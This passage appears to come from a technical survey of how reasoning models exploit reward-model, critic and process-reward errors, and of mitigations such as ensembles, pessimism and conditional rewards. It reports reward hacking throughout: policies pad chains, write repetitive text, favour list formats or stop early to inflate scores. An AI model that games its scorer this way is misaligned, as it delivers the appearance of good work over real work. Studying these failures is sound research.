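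Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They compared ensembles of reward models that had been pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage of training. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles worked better, as one would expect if their errors were less alike. But neither kind stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the scores. For instance, when every member of an ensemble overrated answers formatted as lists, the policy learned to write lists and the members did not disagree.

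The two results are compatible. Coste and colleagues' small models were trained to imitate another reward model, so many of their errors probably came from limited data and wrong labels, which affect each ensemble member differently. A preference for lists can come from the human comparisons that all the members are trained on, and retraining on the same comparisons won't remove it.

Later work has the same limitation. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models into a single network, which takes much less compute to run than an ensemble. A policy trained with this network won about 79% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. But they warn that if every member relies on the length of the text, the averaged model probably will too. Similar shared errors seem to occur in mathematical reasoning, since the language-model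 judges in Iyengar's study often accepted the same wrong answers.

### An ensemble inside the search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, built an ensemble into the value model and used it to choose steps. Their earlier work had found that value-guided search often discards every valid prefix. They suspected that the value model was unreliable on kinds of reasoning rare in its training data, and they wanted the search to account for this.

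An ordinary value model turns the text into a list of numbers, x, and calculates the value as a weighted sum, x·b. The new model adds a second term:

value = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ

W₀ is a fixed table of random weights, W is a table of learned weights, and ζ selects or mixes ten components, which act as the members of the ensemble. During training, every component learns to predict whether the answer is correct, so W learns to cancel the random effect of W₀. The cancellation is nearly complete where there was plenty of similar training data, so the components agree there, but they disagree on unfamiliar text because the random effect remains.

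To choose which prefixes to keep, the search uses a procedure called Group Thompson Sampling:

1. Draw a random ζ and calculate every candidate's value with it.
2. Keep the candidate with the highest value.
3. Repeat with a new ζ until the required number of different candidates has been kept. If the same ones keep winning, fill the remaining places at random.

In each draw, a candidate's chance of winning equals the model's estimated probability that it is the best. A candidate with a middling average score can therefore survive if its score is uncertain, whereas a search that keeps only the highest averages would always discard it.

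They tested the method on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table compares the method's coverage with that of the two existing methods.

| Finished chains | Repeated sampling | Ordinary guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

At 16 chains, the new method recovers almost all of the coverage that ordinary search loses, but it doesn't beat plain sampling. Like ordinary search, it generates far more text than plain sampling. With a single chain, it is 7.6 points worse than ordinary search. The random draws make the chains more varied, which improves coverage because only one chain needs to be right, but this variety hurts when the system returns just one chain.

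The method also does the opposite of the clipped minimum, giving uncertain candidates a chance instead of marking them down. Yu and colleagues went further by adding one standard deviation to each candidate's average score and keeping the candidates with the highest totals, but this did worse than the ordinary value model. One likely reason is that it favours candidates with the least reliable scores, including those the model overrates.

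In a separate test, they took selections from an ordinary search that filled eight places from 64 candidates, and kept only the selections where at least one candidate could still lead to the right answer. The new method reduced the number of selections that missed every such candidate by 14% when these candidates were rare and by 6% when they were more common.

All ten components take the same x as input, and training W doesn't change how the model calculates x. If x leaves out the detail that makes a step wrong, no component can detect the mistake, and all ten may give the step a high value. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a confident prediction can still be wrong, and they report that the method is ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where the value model is poor.

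## Does pessimism about unfamiliar chains prevent bad choices?

An ensemble exposes a mistake only if its members disagree about it. Pessimism is broader because it lowers a candidate's score whenever the scorer has little basis for judging it, usually because the candidate looks unlike the training data. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't test new ones.

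Suppose the record contains two next steps from some prefix, and a network values them at 0.8 and 0.7. The network also gives 0.95 to a third step that isn't in the record. A bootstrapped maximum then uses 0.95 as the training target for the prefix. If the program could act, it would try the third step and correct the estimate from the result. With a fixed record, there is no new result to correct the estimate, and each backup carries it to earlier prefixes. Fitted Q-iteration in Q∗ has the same risk.

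### Two ways to learn from a fixed record

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the usual target but adds a penalty to the loss:

c · [ln Σ_a exp V(s + a) − V(s + a_data)]

Here a_data is the recorded step and c sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of all possible next steps, especially the higher ones, and the second raises the value of the recorded step. If the record contains only the step worth 0.8, the penalty raises that value and lowers the other two. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough c, the estimated value of the learned policy is on average no higher than its true value. The penalty lowers the value of an unrecorded step even if that step is excellent.

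Kostrikov, Nair and Levine's implicit Q-learning (2021) uses the network's values only for recorded steps. It estimates a high expectile of those values, the same lopsided average that VerifierQ uses. If the recorded next steps are worth 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, an expectile with a weight of 0.9 gives 0.82, compared with an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9. Upward errors on recorded steps still count for more than downward ones, so some maximization bias remains.

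Both methods correct values during training, but few step-value models take a maximum over estimates then. For reasoning, pessimism therefore matters mainly when a system chooses among finished or partial chains.

### Lower confidence bounds

Let x be a candidate's estimate, v its true value, and Γ a margin wide enough that x is never further than Γ from v. A pessimistic system picks the candidate with the highest lower bound, x − Γ. If p is its pick and b is the best candidate, then:

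v_p ≥ x_p − Γ_p ≥ x_b − Γ_b ≥ v_b − 2Γ_b

The first and last inequalities hold because the margins are valid, and the middle one holds because p has the highest lower bound. The system therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best candidate, however uncertain the others are. Picking the highest estimate guarantees only that the loss is at most Γ_b + Γ_p, which can be very large if the scorer has no information about p.

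Jin, Yang and Wang extended this argument to sequences of decisions in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). With high probability, their method falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The data must therefore cover the decisions of a good policy, but not every mistake that another policy might make. If the data miss the good path, its margins are wide and the bound is too loose to be useful.

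Pessimism works well on the earlier example of unequal noise, where the best-scoring flawed step overtook the best-scoring sound step when there were seven of each. Subtracting one standard deviation of the noise from each score raises that number to about 60, and subtracting two raises it to about 1,400. But this assumes the system knows how noisy each score is. If a scorer is confident about a wrong step, its margin is too narrow and the proof no longer applies.

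### Limiting how far the choice can move

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply pessimism to the choice among complete answers. They write ε² for the scorer's mean squared error on answers sampled from the policy. Best-of-N can make any particular answer up to N times as likely as it was under the policy, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns can reach Nε², which corresponds to a typical error of about ε√N. Their upper bound on the loss contains this term, and they construct cases where best-of-N loses about that much.

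Suppose one answer in four is correct, with a true quality and a score of 0.9. One in 1,000 is exploitative, with a true quality of 0 but a score of 1. The rest have a true quality and a score of 0. The scores' mean squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-16 returns a correct answer 97% of the time, best-of-1,000 37% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost never.

The remedy, called InferenceTimePessimism, works like this:

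1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), choosing λ so that the weights average 1. The setting β controls the strength of the pessimism.
3. Go through a set of sampled answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the method accepts none, return one more sample from the policy. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues fell back on best-of-N instead.

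With plenty of samples, the example gives these results:

| β | Correct answer | Exploitative answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81% | under 1% | 18% |
| 1 | 42% | under 1% | 58% |

At β = 0.05, an exploitative answer gets only 1.5 times the weight of a correct one. Correct answers are 250 times as common, so the method nearly always returns a correct one. The method limits how much more likely any answer can become, without estimating the uncertainty of individual answers. This protects against rare exploits but not common ones. If a quarter of all answers were exploitative and another quarter correct, β = 0.05 would return an exploitative answer 75% of the time.

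The guarantee depends on coverage, in a different sense from pass@k. For each answer from a target policy that is better than the original, we can calculate how many times more likely the target is to write it than the original policy is. C is the average of these ratios over the target's answers. For a target that writes only the correct answers, in their original proportions, C is 1 divided by the original accuracy, or 4 in the example. With the right β, the loss is at most a constant times ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Best-of-N can be much worse even with the ideal N, since for a fixed C its worst-case loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.1 when ε is 0.03.

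Choosing the right β requires knowing ε and C, which nobody knows in practice. The method is also "scaling-monotonic" only in a limited sense. For any fixed β, accuracy can still decline as N grows, but not below a certain floor.

A more familiar approach weights answers by exp(score/β), which corresponds to a KL penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1, sampling from that distribution can take exp(1/β) candidates. With β = 0.05, that is about 485 million candidates, while the linear weights need about 20 multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

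Huang and colleagues tested their method with 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four on MATH.

| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
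| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped only on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest scorer. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the table uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the gains are small because the true reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Best-of-N is close to optimal for such rewards in theory, and they expect larger gains when the reward also depends on the proof. But the theory requires a moderate N, about 14 in the example above if we ignore constants, so it doesn't explain why best-of-8,192 still worked well with three of the four scorers. More likely, those scorers' highest scores were reliable enough that there was little to correct.

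### When more candidates must eventually hurt

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ask when the quality of the chosen answer must rise and then fall as N grows. They rank answers by score and consider the average true quality at each percentile. The chosen answer's percentile is below u with probability u^N, so these averages determine its expected quality for every N.

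If answer quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, the quality of the answer best-of-N picks also has at most one peak as N grows. If picking the higher-scoring of two answers also beats a random pick, that quality must rise and then fall. In the first case below, 30% of answers are correct in the bottom half of the scores, 70% in the next 45%, and 20% in the top 5%. The second case is the same, except that 90% of answers in the top 0.1% are correct.

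| Candidates | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 58% | 59% |
| 16 | 42% | 43% |
| 64 | 22% | 26% |
| 256 | 20% | 36% |
| 1,024 | 20% | 65% |

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that best-of-N has at most one turning point for any bounded quality curve. The second case contradicts this, since accuracy rises, falls and rises again. Their proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function they apply it to changes with N. The theorem does hold for curves with a single peak. Many real scorers may have such curves, but this has to be checked for each scorer.

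Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs answers that have both the scorer's ratings and trusted ratings. It converts the scorer's ratings to percentiles, then solves for the N at which average quality stops rising. In the first case above, the solution is 3.7, which rounds to 4. The method can also tune soft best-of-N, which keeps N fixed but picks each answer with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random, which allows finer control than choosing a whole number N.

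In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and made the scorer misleading in only the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-N got roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one on general instructions. When the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. The best setting was to ignore the scorer when it was misleading throughout.

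The HedgeTune experiments didn't test reasoning. Known answers would make it easy to calibrate the method for correct answers in mathematics, but calibrating it for sound reasoning would be harder because someone would have to check the steps. HedgeTune also sets one level of caution for all prompts, even though a scorer may be reliable on easy problems and misleading on hard ones.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

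Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, give each answer its own penalty. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers that the policy wrote for GSM8K training problems. The network should predict well on familiar text and badly on unfamiliar text, so its squared error serves as the margin:

adjusted score = score − λ · prediction error

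This method is called caution because it reverses a technique that rewards game-playing programs for finding surprising situations. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated the answers, and an OpenAssistant reward model scored them. The reward model was trained on people's preferences between chat responses, not on checked mathematics. BBH-Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

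| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, ranking by the penalty alone did better than combining it with the reward model. The penalty measures familiarity and ignores correctness, yet it can beat this reward model. That gives little reason to think the reward model had much useful information to protect.

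The MATH-500 figures are surprisingly low. Meta reported 48% on the full MATH test for the same Llama model. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the answer format may be a cause. In the prompt they show, they ask for a final *numerical* answer after a set marker, while many MATH answers are fractions or algebraic expressions. They also note that many answers to easier problems were correct but in the wrong format, and that the penalty alone filters these out. Sampling at a high temperature with a limit of 1,024 tokens would lower accuracy too, though probably not by this much.

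The 1.7% score on BBH-Hard is consistent with this. Many such tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score far above 1.7%. The reward model may have picked long, fluent answers from which the grader couldn't extract a result. If so, much of the benefit came from choosing answers in the expected format. A simple check would be to discard every answer without a readable result and compare the methods again.

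The penalty can also demote answers with faults other than format. In one GSM8K example, the answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 lacked the marker but also contained a real mistake: it calculated half of the wrong person's laundry. The penalty moved it to 996th place, but this example doesn't show which of the two faults made the answer look unfamiliar.

How well the penalty works depends heavily on its design. When the small network predicted random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%, while the best setting of the original design reached 81%. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but chose slightly worse answers, perhaps because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar text.

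Yu and colleagues also prove that the caution method has an advantage over best-of-N in a simplified model where the scorer is wrong only about unfamiliar features. There, best-of-N loses a fixed fraction of the achievable quality, about 29% if the error varies as much as true quality does, while the fraction the caution method loses shrinks to zero as N grows. But best-of-N still improves as N grows in this model, as in the earlier example with equal noise, so the theorem doesn't describe the collapse seen in the experiments.

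They consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it holds back every rare answer, including good ones. A penalty for each answer can in principle be more selective. But both papers found their clearest improvement on GSM8K with weak OpenAssistant chat reward models, and neither shows that pessimism adds much to a scorer trained to check mathematics.

### Treating logits as values

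In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the same concern to beam search with no separate scorer. They treat a language model's logits as Q-values and argue that beam search favours text whose values are too high because the model saw little like it in training.

They start from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct solutions. If z_a is the logit for token a and a* is the token in the solution, the ordinary loss is:

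ln Σ_a exp z_a − z_a*

This is the conservative Q-learning penalty with logits in place of values. Zhang and colleagues add a second loss:

−λ · ln Σ_a exp z_a

They set λ to 0.2 in the main experiments. The new term has the opposite sign to the part of the conservative penalty that pushes values down, so it cancels a fifth of that push. They intend it to raise the value of prefixes from correct solutions relative to other text.

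If we treat logits as values, adding 5 to every logit at a prefix raises the prefix's supposed value by 5 and lowers the added loss by 1. But every probability stays the same, so the ordinary loss and the behaviour of beam search do too. Training can therefore reduce the added loss without changing the text.

Zhang and colleagues fix the constants by assuming that the values obey the Bellman equation. But any language model can satisfy that equation between unfinished prefixes if we set each prefix's value to its log-probability, because each prefix has only one parent. That value measures how likely the model is to write the text, and it need not match the reward at the end of the chain. An "inflated Q-value" then means only that the model assigns too much probability to a bad continuation, which is a problem but not evidence of maximization bias.

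Their theorem that the added loss brings the values of neighbouring prefixes closer together has a related fault. The proof minimises −ln V, but by their own definitions the added loss is −V. If the proof used −V, a gradient step would raise every value by the same amount and leave the gaps unchanged. Even with −ln V, a step can widen a gap when the values are small. For example, a step with a learning rate of 1 turns 0.1 and 0.2 into 10.1 and 5.2.

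The added loss can still change the probabilities by making the model more confident. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.99 and the only other token has 0.01. A full gradient step on the logits widens the gap between them by 0.02 under the ordinary loss, and the added loss widens it by almost 0.2 more. The added loss therefore keeps widening the gap after ordinary training has nearly stopped. When the most probable token is wrong, the added loss pushes its probability up slightly, but the ordinary loss outweighs this effect.

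The results below are for two Qwen models fine-tuned on about 10,000 correct solutions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search keeps five sequences.

| Model and test | Ordinary training, beam | Ordinary training, greedy | Added loss, beam | Added loss, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GSM8K | 79.2% | 81.7% | 83.5% | 80.8% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 48.4% |
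| 7B, GSM8K | 54.7% | 87.3% | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 41.4% | 56.0% | 60.4% | 53.4% |

The 33-point gain for beam search on GSM8K came in a setting where greedy decoding reached 87.3% without the added loss. Across all 18 combinations of model, training data and test, the added loss raised beam search accuracy by an average of 7.4 points. Beam search with the added loss beat ordinary greedy decoding by an average of only 0.7 points, and it did worse in seven of the 18 combinations. The added loss lowered greedy accuracy in 12 of them.

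Pessimism about unfamiliar chains does seem to fix a serious problem with beam search. Before any fine-tuning, the 7B model got 54.6% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and 8.8% with beam search. Length may be one cause, because the search adds up log-probabilities, which are never positive. Every extra token can only lower the total, so a short, incomplete solution can score higher than a full one. The total falls less with each token when the model is more confident. Comparing the lengths of the solutions, or scoring them by average log-probability, would help distinguish this explanation from overestimated values.

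### The cost of pessimism

Penalising rare answers also penalises rare correct ones. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a perfect scorer gives correct answers 1 and all others 0. Best-of-8,192 almost always returns a correct answer. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.05, the setting that worked well against the rare exploit, returns one only 2% of the time, because it can make an answer at most about 21 times as likely as it was under the policy. A smaller β would fix this but would also make the method return the exploit more often. Without better scores or more information about the answer, the method can't distinguish a rare correct answer from a rare exploit.

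Penalizing individual answers has the same problem. Suppose a familiar approach has an estimated value of 0.7 with a margin of 0.05, and an unusual but better one has 0.8 with a margin of 0.2. Their lower bounds are 0.65 and 0.6, so the pessimistic choice is the familiar approach. This does the most harm on hard problems, where right answers are rare and reward models would otherwise outperform majority voting.

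Pessimism also does nothing about flawed reasoning that looks familiar. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in about half of the olympiad solutions that reached a correct answer, so such mistakes may be common in a scorer's training data. If a scorer has learned to reward the words "Checking: this is correct", that phrase will look familiar too. The mathematics experiments described here graded only final answers, so they don't show whether pessimism selects chains with sounder steps.

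### Returning one answer or covering many

Pessimism avoids uncertain candidates, while Group Thompson Sampling deliberately keeps some of them. Both can be right, because they serve different goals.

In the earlier example, one approach has a 60% chance of being the one that works and the other has a 40% chance. A system that returns a single chain should follow the first approach, while one that can keep several chains should try both.

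Trying both familiar and unfamiliar chains makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but this helps only if a later step can identify the correct one. A formal proof checker can do this reliably, so a search for formal proofs can keep unfamiliar candidates until the end. If the same unreliable scorer is used for the final choice, it could overrate an unfamiliar chain at that stage too. A system could keep uncertain partial chains during the search and apply the penalty for uncertainty only when choosing a finished chain.

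## Does training on step values teach a model to write flawed chains?

Search chooses among the chains a policy already writes, while training changes what the policy writes. A rare exploit seldom turns up in a small pool of candidates. But if training rewards it every time it appears, the policy will write it more often and may end up writing little else.

Whether this happens depends on how training uses the value estimates. Methods such as PPO calculate an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted. They make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Training can subtract the critic's estimate from the actual result, as a baseline, or use the estimate in place of the result.

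### Baseline or substitute

A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimates replace the result. For a chain with a single reward R at the end and no discounting, the formula that Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give for the advantage of the next token becomes:

A = (1 − λ) · Σ λ^(k−1) · V(s_k) + λ^(D−1) · R − V(s_0)

Here s_0 is the current prefix, s_k is the prefix k tokens later, and D is the number of tokens still to come. V is the critic's estimate, and the sum runs from k = 1 to D − 1.

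With λ = 1, the formula reduces to R − V(s_0), so the critic supplies only the baseline. The baseline is the same whichever token the policy writes next, so an error in it shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens equally. Because the tokens' probabilities add up to 1, this equal shift does not change the policy update on average. A bad baseline does make the updates noisier, so training needs more samples.

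When λ is below 1, the critic's estimates for later prefixes replace part of the result, and those estimates depend on which token the policy writes. Suppose the policy is equally likely to begin a sound argument, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a flawed one, which succeeds 30% of the time, so the current prefix is worth 0.6. Suppose the critic values everything correctly except the flawed argument, which it values at 0.95 until the answer is checked.

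| λ | Tokens to come | Weight on the real result | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | 1 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.63 | +0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.006 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| 0 | 2 or more | 0 | +0.30 | +0.35 |

With λ = 0.95, a common setting, training favours the flawed argument once more than about 50 tokens remain. The policy moves towards whatever the critic overrates, even without a maximum over estimates, as Fujimoto and colleagues showed for robot control.

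The example is harsh because the critic never lowers its estimate in response to the mistake. With λ = 0.95, most of the weight is on the next 20 tokens or so, so a critic that lowered its estimate within that stretch would do much less damage. The critic also keeps learning, and if it learns from real results, its estimate for the flawed argument falls as the policy writes that argument more often.

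### How accurate are critics?

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, trained a DeepSeek mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on the MATH problems using PPO. They compared the critic's estimates with the results of 256 rollouts per prefix, which keeps the standard error at about 0.03 or less. The critic came within 0.05 of the rollout result for at most 65% of prefixes, and for fewer early in training. It often gave high values to nearly hopeless prefixes and low values to promising ones.

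They also sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance.

The critics were well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in results across the models and problem sets. A critic could achieve that mostly by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between steps in the same problem. Most steps also made little difference to the chance of success, so the best of five may have been only slightly better than the others. But near-ties can't fully explain the critic's mistakes, because estimates from just nine rollouts identified the best step much more reliably than the critic did.

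Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best, so they used this critic only as a baseline, and its errors could do little to bias the policy. When they replaced the critic with rollouts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the updates and two-thirds of the time. The comparison shows that a poor critic slows learning, but not that a policy learns to exploit one.

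### Estimates that are too low

The chains in those experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes much longer chains. They first used two common choices, λ = 0.95 and a critic that starts as a copy of a reward model. The policy's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. It solved only 5.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

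The critic's estimates were too low near the start of each chain. The reward model was trained to score finished answers, so it gave unfinished text a low score, and the critic inherited this bias. Its estimates rose as the text grew, even when the chance of success stayed the same. With λ below 1, each rise counts as a positive advantage. Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages, and they blame this for the shorter answers. One plausible mechanism is that the policy gained most from tokens that made the text look nearly finished.

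So a policy can exploit underestimates too, when the critic is more wrong about some prefixes than others and training treats the resulting differences in value as real progress. Taking the lower of two critics' values would not fix this error.

Yuan and colleagues identified another problem in the critic's training. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95^100, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places before the end. For most of a long chain, the critic was therefore learning from its own later estimates. The resulting errors can go in either direction, since estimates that are too high persist as easily as those that are too low.

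Their first fix was to train the critic, before training the policy, on the results of complete chains from a fixed policy. Their second was to use λ = 1 for the critic's targets throughout, while keeping a lower λ for the policy. The table shows AIME accuracy with both fixes and different settings for the policy.

| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
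| 1 | 29.4% |

The setting that worked best in VinePPO did worst here. Chain length may explain the difference, because these chains could run to about 8,000 tokens, and a single result is a very noisy measure of how much each token helped. Even with λ = 0.99, the real result has almost no direct weight for tokens more than 500 places from the end. The policy therefore learned mostly from the critic's estimates, and it still got better at reaching right answers. This shows that bootstrapped estimates don't have to ruin reasoning, at least when the critic itself learns from real results.

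Two of the paper's arguments are weaker than they look. Yuan and colleagues' proof that the policy can use any critic without adding bias removes only the baseline, V(s_0). The estimates for later prefixes remain in the formula, and errors in them still bias the update. The paper reports an accuracy of 29.4% without separate settings for the critic and the policy, but three of the four test results in that row are identical to those for λ = 1, so the two configurations appear to be the same. If so, the result shows that noise in the policy's updates lowers accuracy, but it provides no evidence about a critic that learns from its own estimates.

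*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the chain, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.5 and a chain of 8,000 tokens, λ is 0.99975, and the real result keeps a weight of about 0.14 even for the first token. The full method scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, about 10 points more than the best earlier method without a critic. The method also includes several changes unrelated to λ, so the score doesn't measure its effect alone.

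### When is a critic worth having?

Many developers have stopped using critics, and they usually choose GRPO instead. It samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't identify which steps helped, but it also avoids training the policy on a critic's errors.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few chains, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 chains per update. With 1,024 or more, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied most on the critic's estimates and roughly tied with the others. On long terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 chains per update, and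 the two methods roughly tied when each update used 2,048.

Their explanation is that more data averages out noise but not bias. They measure how well an update based on B chains points in the direction that would raise the expected reward fastest, and approximate this as:

c / √(1 + ν/B)

The alignment, c, is the score with unlimited data, and ν measures the noise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With 64 chains, the critic scores higher (0.50 versus 0.23), but with 4,096 chains, GRPO does (0.85 versus 0.79).

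In a simulated running robot, where alignment could be measured directly, the version that relied most on the critic became less aligned as training went on. We would expect this if the policy were drifting towards the critic's errors, but the measurements don't establish the cause. The paper has no such measurements for language models. Its mathematics runs rewarded only the final answer, and it reports only their accuracy, so the results don't show whether either method leads to more flawed steps.

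### Step scores as rewards

A PRM that supplies the reward is more dangerous than a critic, because developers usually leave the PRM unchanged during training, while real results can correct a critic. If the reward includes no check of the final answer, nothing offsets the inflated score when the policy finds text that the PRM overrates.

How training combines the step scores also matters. The table compares four common methods on a short answer, a normal one and a padded one.

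| Chain | Sum | Average | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, scoring 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Five steps, each scoring 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.53 |
| The same five, plus 20 repeats scoring 0.8 | 20.5 | 0.82 | 0.8 | −4.99 |

Summing the step scores rewards the policy for every extra step, however useless. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw this effect when they trained a Qwen mathematics model using only the scores of a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy learned to write very long, repetitive text.

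In one of their examples, the fourth and sixth terms of an arithmetic sequence add up to 18, and the question asks for the sum of the first nine terms. The policy correctly finds that the fifth term is 9, which gives a sum of 81. It then writes 9 · 99 instead of 9 · 9, starts again, repeats a heading about the first nine terms and ends with line after line of "Let9". This chain is exploitative, and any reader would notice. A scorer that ranks the steps within a chain led to the same behaviour.

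Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also blamed the summing of step scores. In their experiments, summing made training collapse almost immediately, and the policy learned to write the planning steps that the PRM scored highly without going on to solve the problem. Their method, PURE, values a step by the minimum of the scores still to come, so padding can't raise the value and good steps can't make up for a bad one. With this change, training on PRM scores alone reached accuracy comparable to that of training on checked answers.

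Using the minimum step score can also be exploited because it can favour short answers, as every extra step is another chance of a low score. If sound steps have scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, a one-step answer averages 0.9, but the minimum over five steps averages 0.83. Cheng and colleagues saw policies that wrote a single step, or a short reply unrelated to the problem. Adding checked answers for about a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation further.

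### Shorter answers

Checking the answer doesn't always help enough. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes two attempts to add PRM scores to a reward for the right answer when training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve problems that include diagrams. One added the average score to the whole answer's reward, and the other gave each step its own score. Both produced shorter answers with fewer steps and were less accurate than GRPO with the answer reward alone.

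The researchers trace this to the PRM's labels. Once a solution has gone wrong, later steps rarely lead to the right answer, so late steps get bad labels more often than early ones. The PRM then tends to give late steps low scores. If five steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, they average 0.85, while the first two average 0.925. The policy can therefore raise its average by stopping early. The paper describes the policy as reasoning more passively and relying on simple patterns in the question. The measurements cover only length, number of steps and accuracy, so they don't show how many of the remaining steps were invalid.

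The PRM still ranked complete answers well during training, and sharp drops in its scores remained a useful sign of error. The researchers therefore changed the reward:

- A right answer earns 1 if the step scores never drop sharply.
- A right answer earns 1 − γ if they do, where γ is a fixed penalty.
- A wrong answer earns 0.

This limits what the policy can gain from high PRM scores, since no score can make up for a wrong answer. Training with this reward raised the model's average on six problem sets from 54.7 to 58.2, and the method also beat plain GRPO. However, the researchers tested the warning sign by how often it appeared in chains with wrong answers, so it is unclear how often the penalised chains with right answers contained a mistake.

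### Linking the steps to the answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a different reward, called conditional reward modeling. Their network estimates h, the chance that a step contains a fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − h). These rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds, so the total can never exceed zero and padding can't raise it.

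The table shows simple averages of their accuracy results on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Answer checks only | – | 43.7% |

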